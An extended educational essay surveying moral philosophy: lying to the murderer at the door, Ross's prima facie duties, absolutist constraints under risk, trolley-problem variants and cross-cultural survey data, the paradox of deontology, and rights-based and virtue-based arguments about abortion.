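Korsgaard's argument has some strange results of its own. She considers a philanthropist who pretends to be conducting a survey in order to find deserving people to give money to. Someone who sees through the pretence could lie to get the money, and the argument doesn't show that this lie is wrong. Korsgaard says only that there is no good moral reason to tell it, and that it would be better to tell the philanthropist to stop being sneaky. Timmermann notes that in traditional versions the murderer openly carries a weapon, and asks why we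 should be free to lie to a devious murderer but not to an honest one. Korsgaard can answer that a lie is also a legitimate defence against force, as Kant did in his lectures of the 1770s, where he called such a lie a weapon of defence.

By the 1790s, though, Kant saw truthfulness as a duty that speakers owe to themselves. If it is, nothing the murderer does can release the householder from it. Karin Nisenbaum (2025), in *Getting at the Root of Evil*, also points out that Kant did not base his ban on lying on a duty to the listener, although Korsgaard's test suggests that he did. Korsgaard's theory therefore differs from Kant's, though it seems better.

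### Other attempts to soften the verdict

Timmermann's introduction to *Kant and the Supposed Right to Lie* (2025) reviews several attempts to explain away the strict view of lying in Kant's essay. Otfried Höffe argues that the essay is about law, not ethics, but Kant was just as strict about lying in his ethical writings. Wood suggests that Kant exaggerated to impress on his audience how serious lying is. Timmermann replies that Kant would then have been lying to prevent lies. H. J. Paton blamed old age and bad temper, which might explain why Kant wrote the essay but can't explain why he held the same view elsewhere.

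Other philosophers accept the ban on lying but look for another reply to the murderer. Augustine, who also thought all lies wrong, recommended saying, "I know where he is but I will never point it out." The German philosopher J. G. Fichte, writing soon after Kant, thought the householder should refuse to answer, urge the murderer to give up his plan, and otherwise take the victim's side. Nisenbaum gives Fichte's answer a qualified defence. Fichte believed that people do evil because they fail to reflect, so a direct appeal treats the murderer as someone who could still do better. These answers are brave and might work on some murderers, but they are not available in Kant's version, where the householder has to say yes or no.

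Hardly anyone who considers that version thinks the householder should say yes. This judgement is about as secure as moral judgements get, and the people who make it usually have nothing to gain from it. In reflective equilibrium, it counts heavily against an absolute ban on lying, but much less against the idea that lying is wrong for reasons other than its results, since a real reason can still be outweighed by a stronger one.

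### Ross's plural duties

Samuel Johnson, the eighteenth-century English writer, held that we may lie to the murderer because we have a previous obligation not to betray a man to him. He was not adding up results, but setting one duty against another. W. D. Ross made this idea into a theory in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed seven kinds of prima facie duty, without claiming that the list was complete:

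| Duty | What it asks | In the murderer case |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Keep promises, including the implied promise to speak truthfully | Tell the truth, but also keep faith with a friend who was promised shelter |
| Reparation | Make up for wrongs one has done | Nothing |
| Gratitude | Repay others' kindness | Protect the friend, if the friend has been kind |
| Justice | See that people get the happiness they deserve | Protect the friend, who does not deserve to die |
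| Beneficence | Make other people's lives better | Save the friend |
| Self-improvement | Improve one's own character and understanding | Little or nothing |
| Non-maleficence | Do not harm others | Do not help the murderer find the friend |

Truthfulness matters here, but it is plainly outweighed. Ross can explain why lying to a lender is wrong and lying to a murderer is right without testing maxims or treating an honest answer as harmless.

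Ross's theory differs from consequentialism. Suppose that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for another. A consequentialist has to favour breaking it. Ross thought the promise should still be kept, and that only a much larger difference in results could justify breaking it.

The main complaint is that Ross gave no rule for weighing the duties. He thought some were generally stricter than others, and that avoiding harm usually matters more than doing good, but he offered no ranking that holds in every case. People must finally use their judgement to decide what to do, and he thought such judgements are never certain. Nobody needs a rule to deal with the murderer, but if two people disagree about whether Malory must spend a month's wages to scatter the neighbour's ashes, Ross can only ask them to look again at the details.

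Ross would answer that a simple rule is no use if it gives the wrong results. People often weigh things without a formula, such as when choosing between an interesting job and a well-paid one. Consequentialists who believe in several objective goods also have to weigh goods such as friendship and knowledge against each other. So the lack of a formula is not a special defect of Ross's theory, though it leaves more room for bias and for disagreement that argument can't resolve. Critics also complain that he gave no single explanation of why these seven duties belong on the list, whereas Hooker's rule consequentialism offers one.

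Jonathan Dancy thinks that even Ross relied too much on principles. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) he defends particularism, the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles. His main argument is that a feature can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. If I borrow a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but if I discover that you stole it from the library, I may have no reason at all to do so. Unlike Ross, Dancy can say that nothing counts against the householder's lie.

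A defender of principles could amend the principle to "Return what you borrow to its rightful owner." Dancy doubts that anyone could finish adding such conditions. Even if he is right, people who live together need to know what to expect from one another, and sharing some principles makes that easier. Dancy's examples are better evidence that short principles have exceptions than that morality has no principles.

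### Absolute duties under risk

Some philosophers give up the absolute ban on lying but keep a few other absolute duties, such as the duty never to kill an innocent person. Kant suggested that people who do their duty need not answer for uncertain results, but people can also be uncertain whether an act would violate a duty. Driving a friend to the airport, for example, carries a small risk of killing a pedestrian, and an absolutist who forbade every such risk would forbid almost everything.

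A natural solution is to limit the risk, for example by permitting an act only if the chance that it will kill an innocent person is below 10 per cent. Anyone who proposes this must explain why the limit should be 10 per cent and not 9 or 11. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, by Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), describes a worse problem.

In their example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* also discusses, two skiers are coming down different paths. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier. You believe that you may shoot a skier who means to kill, but must never shoot one who is merely unaware of the danger. Suppose the chance that a skier is innocent is 6 per cent for each, and that the two chances are independent. Each shot is below the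 limit, so you may fire either one. But the chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is

1 − (0.94 × 0.94) = 0.1164

or about 11.6 per cent, which is above the limit. It seems that you may shoot the first skier and may shoot the second, but may not shoot both. With twelve such skiers, the chance of killing at least one innocent person would be more than half.

The absolutist might reply that we should judge each shot separately. Jackson and Smith then suppose that you have one bullet and can hit both skiers with it. That act carries the whole 11.6 per cent risk, so the limit would forbid it. The absolutist would then have to say that you may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one, which is hard to believe.

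Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, propose applying the limit to each potential victim instead of each act. Neither skier faces more than a 6 per cent risk of being wrongly killed, so you may shoot both, with one bullet or two. This fits the idea that constraints protect individuals, but the problem returns when several acts endanger the same person. Michael Huemer adds that the proposal favours spreading risks. It would forbid an act that exposed one innocent person to an 11 per cent risk of death, but allow one that exposed each of a hundred innocent people to a 9 per cent risk, which would kill nine of them on average.

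In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Christian Tarsney (2018) tries to show where a limit could come from. Suppose you have tickets to a game but may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house today. If you did promise, helping is better than any pleasure and going to the game is worse than any inconvenience. If you didn't, the game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5. Tarsney asks, for every level of value, which option has the better chance of reaching at least that level. Painting is certain to be worth at least 5, but it is worth 20 or more only if you promised. The game is worth 20 only if you didn't promise. Once the chance that you promised is 50 per cent or more, painting does at least as well at every level and better at some, so it would be irrational to go to the game.

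This makes the limit less arbitrary, and it doesn't require an exact figure for how bad it is to break a promise. But 50 per cent seems far too high for a risk of killing someone, and Tarsney admits that his answer to the problem of combined acts is intuitively imperfect.

An absolutist could instead always choose the option with the lowest chance of violating a duty, whatever the other consequences. That would rule out the drive to the airport if staying at home were even slightly safer. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that absolutists can give usable guidance if they ignore very small risks. This would permit the drive, but a 6 per cent risk is too large to ignore.

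Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach put a ceiling on the value of saving lives. Suppose saving any number of lives is worth less than 100, while killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. Then it can never be right to kill someone you know to be innocent, but it can be right to run a risk of less than 10 per cent of killing an innocent person if enough lives are at stake. This explains the limit on risk rather than just asserting it. It also gives the same answer whether you use one bullet or two, though the answer may be strange. Suppose saving ten people is worth 70 and saving twenty is worth 90. Shooting one skier has an expected harm of 60, so it is worth doing, but shooting both has an expected harm of 120, so it isn't. On this view, you should save one group and let the other die, even though you would have saved that second group if it had been the only one.

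Threshold deontologists avoid this by giving up absolutism. They hold that a constraint applies until enough is at stake, for example that we may kill an innocent person only to save at least 1,000 others. We can represent this by counting a killing as 1,000 times as bad as a death that one fails to prevent. At a 6 per cent risk, the expected harm of shooting a skier is equivalent to 60 deaths and the shot saves ten people, so you should shoot neither skier. At a 0.5 per cent risk, the expected harm falls to 5 deaths per skier, so you should shoot both. Shooting both skiers doubles both the expected harm and the number of people saved, so it is always justified if each shot is justified, and never if neither is.

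The figure of 1,000 is no easier to justify than the 10 per cent limit, and Korsgaard's question about how bad something must be to count as "very bad" applies here too. Threshold deontologists can reply that many real boundaries are vague, and that people can know that one life is too few and a million is enough without knowing exactly where the line falls. Tarsney instead objects that assigning each wrong a finite weight gives up most of what made deontology distinctive. A threshold deontologist might accept this, since the view still provides a strong reason not to kill, and that reason doesn't depend only on the number of deaths.

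## The runaway trolley, the transplant surgeon and killing one to save five

A threshold of 1,000 lives is hard to reconcile with a case in which most people would kill one person to save five. Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) describes the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five people are working on the first track and one on the second. Foot thought we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one. She compared the driver with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people are appalled by that idea, though it would also sacrifice one life to save five.

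The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named this puzzle the trolley problem. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) set out most of the variants philosophers still use. In every case below, five people will die unless you act, and one will die if you do.

| Case | Who dies if you act | By what means | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | A worker on a side track | You steer your own runaway trolley onto the side track | Permissible |
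| Switch | A worker on a side track | You are a passer-by and throw a switch that diverts the trolley | Permissible |
| Loop | A heavy worker on a side track that loops back towards the five | You throw the switch, and the worker's body stops the trolley | Permissible, with more unease |
| Footbridge | A heavy man next to you on a bridge | You push him onto the track, and his body stops the trolley | Wrong |
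| Transplant | A healthy young man who came for a check-up | You are a surgeon and cut him up to give his organs to five patients | Wrong |
| Hospital | A patient who can't be moved | You make a gas that cures five patients, and its fumes enter the sixth patient's room | Wrong |

Philosophers deliberately make these cases artificial so that rival principles imply different verdicts. Frances Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, compares them to scientific experiments for this reason.

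### Four principles and six cases

The next table applies four principles to the six cases. Bold marks a clash with the usual verdict.

| Case | Act utilitarianism | Doing and allowing | Double effect | Using as a means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Switch | Permits | **Forbids** | Permits | Permits |
| Loop | Permits | **Forbids** | **Probably forbids** | **Forbids** |
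| Footbridge | **Permits** | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Transplant | **Permits** | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Hospital | **Permits** | Forbids | **Permits** | **Permits** |

Act utilitarianism requires the killing in all six cases, since one death is better than five. A utilitarian would add that in real life people would stop going for check-ups if surgeons killed patients for their organs. But if the surgeon could make the death look natural and nobody would ever find out, the killing would have the best results, and most people would still think it wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, some consequentialists answer that we have a duty not to make the world worse but no duty to make it better. That would rule out the killing in Transplant, but it is unclear why someone who cares only about results would accept the restriction.

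Foot's own solution is that negative duties, such as not killing, are generally stricter than positive duties, such as helping people in danger. The driver will kill someone on either track, so both options breach the same negative duty, and killing one person is better than killing five. The surgeon has to choose between killing one person and letting five die, so the stricter duty forbids the operation. The same principle allows you to refuse if a tyrant threatens to torture five people unless you torture one.

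Some philosophers doubt that the difference between doing and allowing harm matters in itself. James Rachels described Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, and Jones, who plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Jones seems just as bad as Smith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives Warren Quinn's reply that killing is harder to justify than letting die, but that letting someone die without justification can be just as bad as killing them without justification. Similarly, the police need less justification than other people to enter your home, but it is no less bad when they break in without any. Kamm supports Quinn's side with a case in which there are five people on each track. If killing were no worse than letting die, it wouldn't matter whether a bystander threw the switch, but plainly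 the bystander must not touch it.

The distinction probably matters, but it can't explain all six verdicts. A bystander who throws the switch kills one person, while a bystander who does nothing lets five die. Foot's principle therefore forbids turning the trolley in Switch, though most people think turning it is permissible. Kamm argues that the principle also permits too much. Suppose the driver can't steer, but can press a button that topples a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path. This driver must also kill either five people or one, so the principle permits pressing the button, yet doing so seems as wrong as cutting up the surgeon's patient.

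**Double effect.** Catholic philosophers developed the doctrine of double effect from Thomas Aquinas's defence of killing in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a standard version, on which you may cause a harm that you foresee if you meet four conditions:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. You intend the good effect and not the bad one.
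3. The bad effect is not your means to the good one.
4. You have a serious enough reason to allow the bad effect.

The doctrine can explain why many people condemn a pilot who bombs civilians to break the enemy's will, but not one who bombs a munitions factory knowing that the same number of civilians will die nearby. It seems to explain Switch and Transplant too. The bystander would still save the five if the worker on the side track jumped clear, whereas the surgeon's plan would fail if the young man escaped.

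Foot invented the Hospital case to show that the doctrine of double effect isn't enough to explain when we may let one person die to save five. In this case, a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but doing so releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. The sixth patient's death is of no use to anyone, so it is purely a side effect, and the doctrine should permit making the gas. But Foot thought it would be wrong to make it, and that the patient's relatives could probably sue.

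It is also hard to say what a person intends. Foot imagined cavers trapped by rising water behind a fat man stuck in the only exit. They blow him up with dynamite and explain that they didn't intend to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. Nobody would accept this excuse, but the person on the footbridge could say something similar, because stopping the trolley requires the man's body, not his death. Quinn tried to fix this by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in a plan that depends on that involvement. By this test, the push is wrong whether or not the agent intends the man to die. But turning the trolley in Loop seems to be wrong as well, and the test doesn't help with Hospital.

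Our moral views may also influence what we think people intend. If someone diverted a trolley onto a worker to save a rare wildflower, many people would say he killed the worker intentionally. They would be less likely to say so if he did it to save five people, although the worker's death is a side effect in both cases. If we judge what someone intended partly by whether the act was wrong, the intention can't explain why the act was wrong.

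Kant's formula of humanity suggests that the surgeon acts wrongly by using the young man merely as a means. Thomson proposed testing for this by asking whether you could still save the five if the one person vanished just before you acted. You could in Switch, because the trolley would roll down an empty track, but not in Transplant or Footbridge.

Saving the five in Loop also depends on the one person being there, because an empty side track would carry the trolley round to the five. Thomson thought that turning the trolley was still permissible, since a few extra metres of track can't make a major moral difference. Someone who trusts the principle against using people more than this verdict could decide that turning the trolley in Loop is wrong. But the principle still wouldn't explain Hospital, where killing the sixth patient seems wrong even though nobody uses them.

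Thomson's 1985 alternative was that you may save five people by making something that already threatens them threaten one person instead, provided that the steps you take don't themselves violate that person's rights. Turning a trolley meets both conditions. Pushing a man off a bridge violates his rights even if he lands unhurt, and the surgeon and the maker of the gas each create a new threat. Her proposal fits all six cases, but she built it to fit them, and she admitted that she didn't see clearly why redirecting threats should have a special exemption. The rights condition also needs adjusting, because many people would say that the bystander could take the lone worker's nail file without permission if it was needed to work the switch.

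### Thomson changes her mind

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson concluded that the bystander must not throw the switch. She added a third option, in which the bystander sends the trolley down another side track and is killed instead. Morality doesn't require that sacrifice, but Thomson argued that if you won't make a sacrifice for a good deed yourself, you can't force a stranger to make it. *The Trolley Non-Problem?*, a blog post that supports her conclusion, quotes her comparison with a person who wants to give to Oxfam but steals someone else's money because they don't feel like using their own.

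Most bystanders don't have the third option of turning the trolley onto themselves, but Thomson thought that those who wouldn't take it can't decently sacrifice the worker instead. Even a bystander who would take it lacks the worker's consent. Drivers are different, because a driver who fails to turn will kill five people. If Thomson is right, Foot's principle gives the correct answer in every row of the table.

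In *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, Robert Shaver (2011) objects that what you can decently feel entitled to do differs from what you are permitted to do. Suppose you are so selfish that you wouldn't accept a blackened toenail to save five lives. You couldn't decently demand that a stranger accept one, but you should still blacken the stranger's toenail if that is the only way to save the five. Thomson could reply that you were required to accept the blackened toenail but are not required to give up your life.

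Kamm has examples that avoid this reply. If you have a spare life preserver, you may throw it to five drowning people who can share it rather than to one other, even though you wouldn't have been required to drown yourself to save them. In that case you only let someone die, but Kamm thinks you may also put a shield around the five people on the track, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and kill someone else. You may do this even if you wouldn't have used the shield when the trolley would bounce towards you. These examples suggest that Thomson's argument forbids too much. Even if Thomson is right about bystanders, Foot's principle still implies that the driver should press the button that topples the man from the bridge.

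### The paradox of deontology

These cases compare killing one person with letting five die by accident. A deeper puzzle arises when the five deaths would also be murders. Suppose five people are each about to murder someone, and you can stop them all only by murdering a sixth person. Deontologists usually say that you must not. Samuel Scheffler asked why, if murder is so terrible, we shouldn't want as few murders as possible. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) compares four possible outcomes, including "Five Killings", in which you do nothing, and "One Killing to Prevent Five". The second contains four fewer murders, so a deontologist has to explain what is so bad about it.

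Many deontologists answer that constraints give people agent-relative reasons, reasons that refer back to the person who has them. A parent has a reason to look after their own child, and would be wrong to neglect that child to get two other parents to look after theirs. Similarly, each of us has a reason not to commit murder ourselves, rather than a shared goal of minimising murder.

This describes the constraint accurately but doesn't fully explain it. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019) describes a gap that appears when all the killings would be the agent's own. Thomson had a case of this kind, in which the surgeon poisoned the five patients to inherit their money and now regrets it. If they die, the surgeon will have murdered five people. If the surgeon cuts up the young man to save them, the surgeon will have murdered only one. A surgeon who aimed to commit as few murders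 as possible would operate, yet Thomson thought this was plainly wrong. The deontologist could say that the constraint applies to what you do now, whatever you have done before. But then it is even harder to see why the present killing should matter so much more than the other five.

Kamm's answer is that constraints reflect the victims' inviolability as persons, meaning that nobody may kill them merely because doing so would produce more good. S. Andrew Schroeder explains in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that this value is unlike most others because nobody's actions can change how inviolable people are. You can prevent murders, but inviolability depends on what morality permits. If morality permitted you to murder one person to save five, all six would have a lower status, including the five you saved.

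This reply explains why the constraint protects the sixth person without appealing to any special interest you have in not being a killer. A critic can answer that there is more than one kind of high status. If others were allowed to kill in order to save you, that might also show how much you matter. The five people about to be murdered may well care more about surviving than about being inviolable. Kamm's account therefore makes sense of the constraint, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who doesn't already think inviolability matters more than rescue.

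### Turning constraints into values

Consequentialists who let Jim rank a killing he commits as worse than one the captain commits can try to build constraints into their theory altogether, a move philosophers call consequentialising. Suppose that, from your point of view, a murder by you has a value of −10 and a murder by anyone else has a value of −1. Murdering one person to prevent five murders is then worth −10 to you, while refusing is worth −5. You should therefore refuse, because refusing brings about the best outcome from your point of view. With eleven potential victims you should kill, as a threshold deontologist might say. An absolutist can replace −10 with minus infinity.

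Douglas Portmore recommends this approach because it combines the attractive idea that it is always permissible to do what has the best outcome with common-sense verdicts about cases like Transplant. James Dreier went further and claimed that every plausible moral view is consequentialist. He argued that we have no idea of a good outcome apart from the idea of an outcome we ought to choose. If so, someone who forbids murder and someone who tells each person to give enormous weight to avoiding committing murder themselves are using different words for the same theory.

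If every plausible theory counts as consequentialist, calling a theory consequentialist tells us almost nothing. Dreier accepts that one could just as well translate every theory into deontology. In consequentialist terms, the dispute about whether to kill one person to prevent five murders would continue as a dispute about how much a murder counts depending on who commits it.

Schroeder adds that two theories can agree about every act and still disagree about why the acts are right. A Kantian thinks the surgeon must respect the young man as a rational being, and a table of values leaves out this explanation. The values can also be hard to believe. To reproduce a rule against lying now, even to prevent your own future lies, you would have to count today's lie as many times worse than an identical lie next week. Stephen Emet notes in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* that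 the approach also gives up impartiality, which is often thought to be one of consequentialism's attractions. An onlooker who gives each murder in the example a value of −1 should hope that you commit yours, even though you ought not to.

Nathan Robert Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues that a consequentialist can accept constraints while keeping a single ranking of outcomes for everyone. If he is right, this would avoid Emet's objection, but it would not by itself restore the Kantian's explanation.

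### What people in 42 countries chose

Thomson reported that everybody she asked thought it wrong to push the man off the footbridge, but a much larger survey found far less agreement. Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza and colleagues surveyed visitors to the Moral Machine website for *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020). Visitors could read Switch, Loop and Footbridge in random order in any of ten languages. For each case, they saw pictures of both options and answered "What should the man in blue do?" The researchers analysed 70,000 people's responses, collected between June 2017 and March 2019, and included only countries where at least 200 people had answered all three questions.

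| Case | Average share choosing to sacrifice one person |
|---|---|
| Switch | 81 per cent |
| Loop | 72 per cent |
| Footbridge | 51 per cent |

The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the levels varied. People in China and Japan were much less willing to sacrifice someone than people in the United States. Willingness was higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships, with correlations of 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who approve of such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others, which is a greater risk where friends are hard to replace. One of the researchers, Iyad Rahwan, cautioned in a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was too early to conclude that the link is causal.

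The figure of 51 per cent can't be generalised to all of humanity, because visitors chose to take part and, of the roughly 20,000 who described themselves, 75 per cent were men, 75 per cent were under 32 and 73 per cent had been to college. Approval in cases like Footbridge has also risen over recent decades, to between 45 and 60 per cent among people born after 1990. The order of the three cases is better supported than the exact levels of approval. An earlier project, Many Labs 2, covered 19 countries and found significantly more support for Switch than for Loop in 11 of them, and significantly more for Loop than for Footbridge in 16.

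An order that appears in so many cultures probably reflects something basic about how people think, which could be either a shared grasp of a moral difference or a shared mistake.

### Greene's case against the reluctance to push

The psychologist Joshua Greene thinks it is largely a mistake. In 2001 he and his colleagues scanned people's brains as they considered moral dilemmas, and found that areas associated with emotion were more active in cases like Footbridge than in cases like Switch. In 2009 they tested what sets off the emotional response. 31 per cent of participants approved of pushing the man by hand, and 33 per cent approved of pushing him with a pole. But 63 per cent approved of using a distant switch to drop him through a trapdoor, and 59 per cent approved when the switch was beside him. So approval depended much more on whether people used their own muscles than on how close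 they were to the victim.

Greene's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People refuse to push mainly because of an automatic emotional response.
2. That response depends heavily on whether the killer uses personal force, meaning muscular effort applied directly to the victim.
3. Whether a killer uses muscles or a switch makes no moral difference.
4. So the refusal to push is poor evidence that pushing is wrong.

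Greene suggests that people evolved an aversion to the kinds of violence our ancestors could commit, which included shoving someone but not throwing a switch. If we reject the judgment that pushing the man in Footbridge is wrong, deontologists lose one of their best-known counterexamples to utilitarianism.

The second premise has good support. Bence Bago and colleagues repeated the 2009 experiments in 45 countries and reported in 2022 that, in every group of countries they compared, personal force made people less willing to accept a killing. But force isn't all that matters. In one of Greene's cases, the agent runs along the bridge to reach a switch and knocks someone off on the way, and about four in five participants approved. People seem to object to force mainly when the victim's body is the means of saving the others, and a defender of double effect would say they are right to.

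Kamm thinks it would be wrong for the driver to topple the man even by pressing a button, not just by an "up close and personal" push. The 63 per cent who approved of the trapdoor disagree with her. That share is still well below the 81 per cent who approved of Switch in Awad's survey, though the two samples aren't strictly comparable. Hospital is a harder case for Greene. Nobody touches the sixth patient, so personal force can't explain why making the gas seems wrong.

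The philosopher Selim Berker objects that Greene's argument doesn't depend on the brain scans. Its third premise is a moral judgement, which Greene reaches as other philosophers do, by thinking about whether the use of muscular force matters morally. Greene can accept this and reply that the experiments are still needed to discover that muscular force affects our verdicts, since few people who refuse to push would give that as their reason.

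Dismissing a judgement because it comes from an emotional or automatic response is also risky, since the belief that five deaths are worse than one may rest on nothing better. Greene's experiments weaken the case against pushing by hand, but a utilitarian defending the surgeon in Transplant must still explain away the judgement that the killing is wrong, and evidence that people dislike shoving isn't enough to do that.

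## Abortion as a question of character and the case for virtue ethics

Foot invented the runaway tram for a paper on abortion, and philosophers have mostly argued about abortion as they do about trolleys, by asking whether a killing violates someone's rights. The virtue ethicist Rosalind Hursthouse thought this approach left out most of what matters in the decision. Two well-known arguments, one on each side, are examples of the approach she was reacting against.

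### The violinist and the lost future

Opponents of abortion often argue that a fetus is a person, that every person has a right to life, and that this right outweighs a woman's right to decide what happens in her own body. In *A Defense of Abortion*, Thomson (1971) doubted the first premise, thinking a newly fertilised egg is no more a person than an acorn is an oak tree. But she granted it for the sake of argument and challenged the other steps.

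Thomson asks you to imagine waking up connected to a famous violinist. He has a fatal kidney disease, only you have the right blood type, and a society of music lovers has kidnapped you so that your kidneys can clean his blood. He will recover if you stay connected for nine months, but he will die if you unplug yourself. She thinks it would be very kind to stay but that you don't have to, even though the violinist is a person with a right to life. A right to life therefore doesn't include a right to use someone else's body. At most it is a right not to be killed unjustly, so opponents of abortion must show both that a fetus is a person and that abortion kills it unjustly.

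One objection is that kidnapping resembles rape, whereas most pregnancies follow from sex that the woman chose. Thomson replies by imagining that people-seeds drift through the air and can take root in your carpet. You fit the best screens you can buy, but one has a flaw and a seed gets in. Thomson thinks the growing person has no right to your house, even though you knew the risk when you opened the window. The analogy supports abortion after failed contraception better than abortion after sex without precautions, and Thomson leaves open whether some unborn children do have a right to use their mother's body. Boonin (1997) defends her against the responsibility objection at greater length.

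Marquis (1989), in *Why Abortion is Immoral*, starts from a different question, which is why it is wrong to kill an adult. His argument has three steps:

1. Killing an adult is wrong mainly because it takes away all the experiences, projects and enjoyments that the victim would otherwise have had.
2. A typical fetus has a future of the same kind.
3. So killing a fetus is, with rare exceptions, about as wrong as killing an adult.

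Marquis doesn't have to decide whether a fetus is a person. He can also explain why it is wrong to kill babies, who have no plans yet, and why granting a request for death might not wrong a dying patient in terrible pain. A rival theory is that killing is wrong because it frustrates the victim's desire to live, which a fetus doesn't have. But this doesn't explain why it is wrong to kill a suicidal teenager who has lost that desire.

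If losing a future is so bad, contraception might seem wrong too. Marquis replies that before conception nothing exists that could lose a future, since no particular pairing of the egg with one of millions of sperm is the victim. *Killing, Abortion, and Contraception* (1990) disputes this, arguing that the pair is the most promising candidate for the victim. Another doubt is whether an embryo that has never been conscious can lose a future in the way an adult can. Marquis compares the embryo to someone who is unconscious for a month and then recovers, but that person, unlike an embryo, has memories and plans to return to.

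Marquis's and Thomson's arguments mostly don't answer each other. Marquis assumes that whether abortion is wrong depends entirely on whether a fetus is the kind of being it is seriously wrong to kill, and Thomson denies this. Her violinist has a valuable future too. If you may unplug yourself from him, the loss of such a future isn't always enough to make a killing wrong. Marquis could reply that he claims only a very strong presumption against killing, and that he set cases of rape aside. But he would have to explain why an ordinary pregnancy doesn't defeat the presumption, which means discussing what pregnancy is like and what it requires of a woman.

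### Hursthouse's question

Thomson thought that an abortion could be within a woman's rights and still be indecent. If a boy eats a whole box of chocolates that was given to him alone, while his little brother watches, he is greedy and callous but not unjust. Similarly, she thought it would be indecent for a woman seven months pregnant to have an abortion just to avoid postponing a trip abroad.

*Virtue Theory and Abortion* (Hursthouse, 1991) makes words like "callous" central to the moral assessment of abortion. Hursthouse separates the morality of abortion from the question of what the law should allow. Even if women have a moral right to end a pregnancy, people can exercise their rights cruelly, selfishly or thoughtlessly, so having the right doesn't determine whether a woman would be acting well. Hursthouse also sets aside the metaphysical dispute about the status of the fetus. She assumes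 that nobody needs academic philosophy to be wise, so a wise decision can't depend on how that dispute turns out. It depends on facts that nearly everyone knows, such as that pregnancy takes nine months and is often painful and dangerous, that it usually ends in the birth of a child, and that parents tend to love their children passionately.

Anyone who takes these facts seriously will see that an abortion is not like a haircut. Hursthouse supports this with the example of miscarriage. It would be callous to think "What a fuss about nothing!" when a friend is grieving for a lost pregnancy, but not when the friend is upset about an appendix scar.

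Hursthouse argues that abortion can be right in one woman's life and wrong in another's. She describes a mother of several children who fears that another baby would make her a worse mother to the ones she has, and women worn out by childbearing or by hard physical work, such as those who hauled coal through tunnels in the nineteenth century. Continuing the pregnancy might be heroic, but a woman isn't callous or self-indulgent because she falls short of heroism. A girl who says she isn't ready to be a mother may be showing proper modesty. But someone who wants only to keep having a good time, or who is waiting for a perfect family at the perfect moment, may be shallow or greedy. Even when the decision is right, guilt may be appropriate if the woman was irresponsible in getting into a position where she had to make it. Hursthouse applies the same reasoning to men, who can be just as light-minded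 about becoming parents.

Hursthouse may not have avoided the question of status. If the overstretched mother had a newborn instead of a pregnancy, nobody would let her kill it to be a better mother to her other children. Hursthouse can reply that a pregnancy makes demands on a woman's body, and that people's feelings about a fetus properly change as it grows. But somebody who believes that an embryo is already a child will see those changing feelings as a failure to recognize it as one. Kornegay (2011), in *Hursthouse’s Virtue Ethics and Abortion*, finds the claim that status is irrelevant puzzling and tries to identify the part it still plays in Hursthouse's view. Aristotle himself, in the *Politics*, allowed abortion only before the embryo has sensation and life. *Abortion and Virtue Ethics* starts from a fuller recognition of the humanity of the fetus and arrives at a near absolute prohibition.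 Hursthouse seems right that rights and status aren't all that matters, but it is hard to decide what counts as callous without some view of what is being destroyed.

### Aristotle on how to live well

The theory behind Hursthouse's paper comes mostly from Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he asks what people ultimately want for its own sake. His answer is *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness" or "flourishing". It isn't a feeling, and people can be wrong about whether they are flourishing, just as they can be wrong about whether they are healthy. Aristotle thought that a good thing of any kind does its characteristic work well, and that the characteristic work of human beings is to live by reason. To flourish is therefore to exercise the virtues over a complete life. He thought this also takes some luck, because extreme poverty or the loss of one's children can ruin the life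 of even a very good person. The Stoics disagreed, holding that virtue alone is enough for flourishing.

Aristotle thought people acquire virtues through practice, becoming just by doing just things, as builders learn to build by building. A child begins by sharing toys because a parent insists, gets used to it, and with luck comes to enjoy it and see the point of it. The feelings matter as much as the behaviour. A person who returns a lost purse after a struggle with temptation has self-control, but a fully honest person wouldn't have been tempted. This may seem unfair to people who find it hard to do right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Philippa Foot's answer that it depends on what makes it hard. Returning the purse is especially admirable if the finder is very poor, but not if the finder is just greedy.

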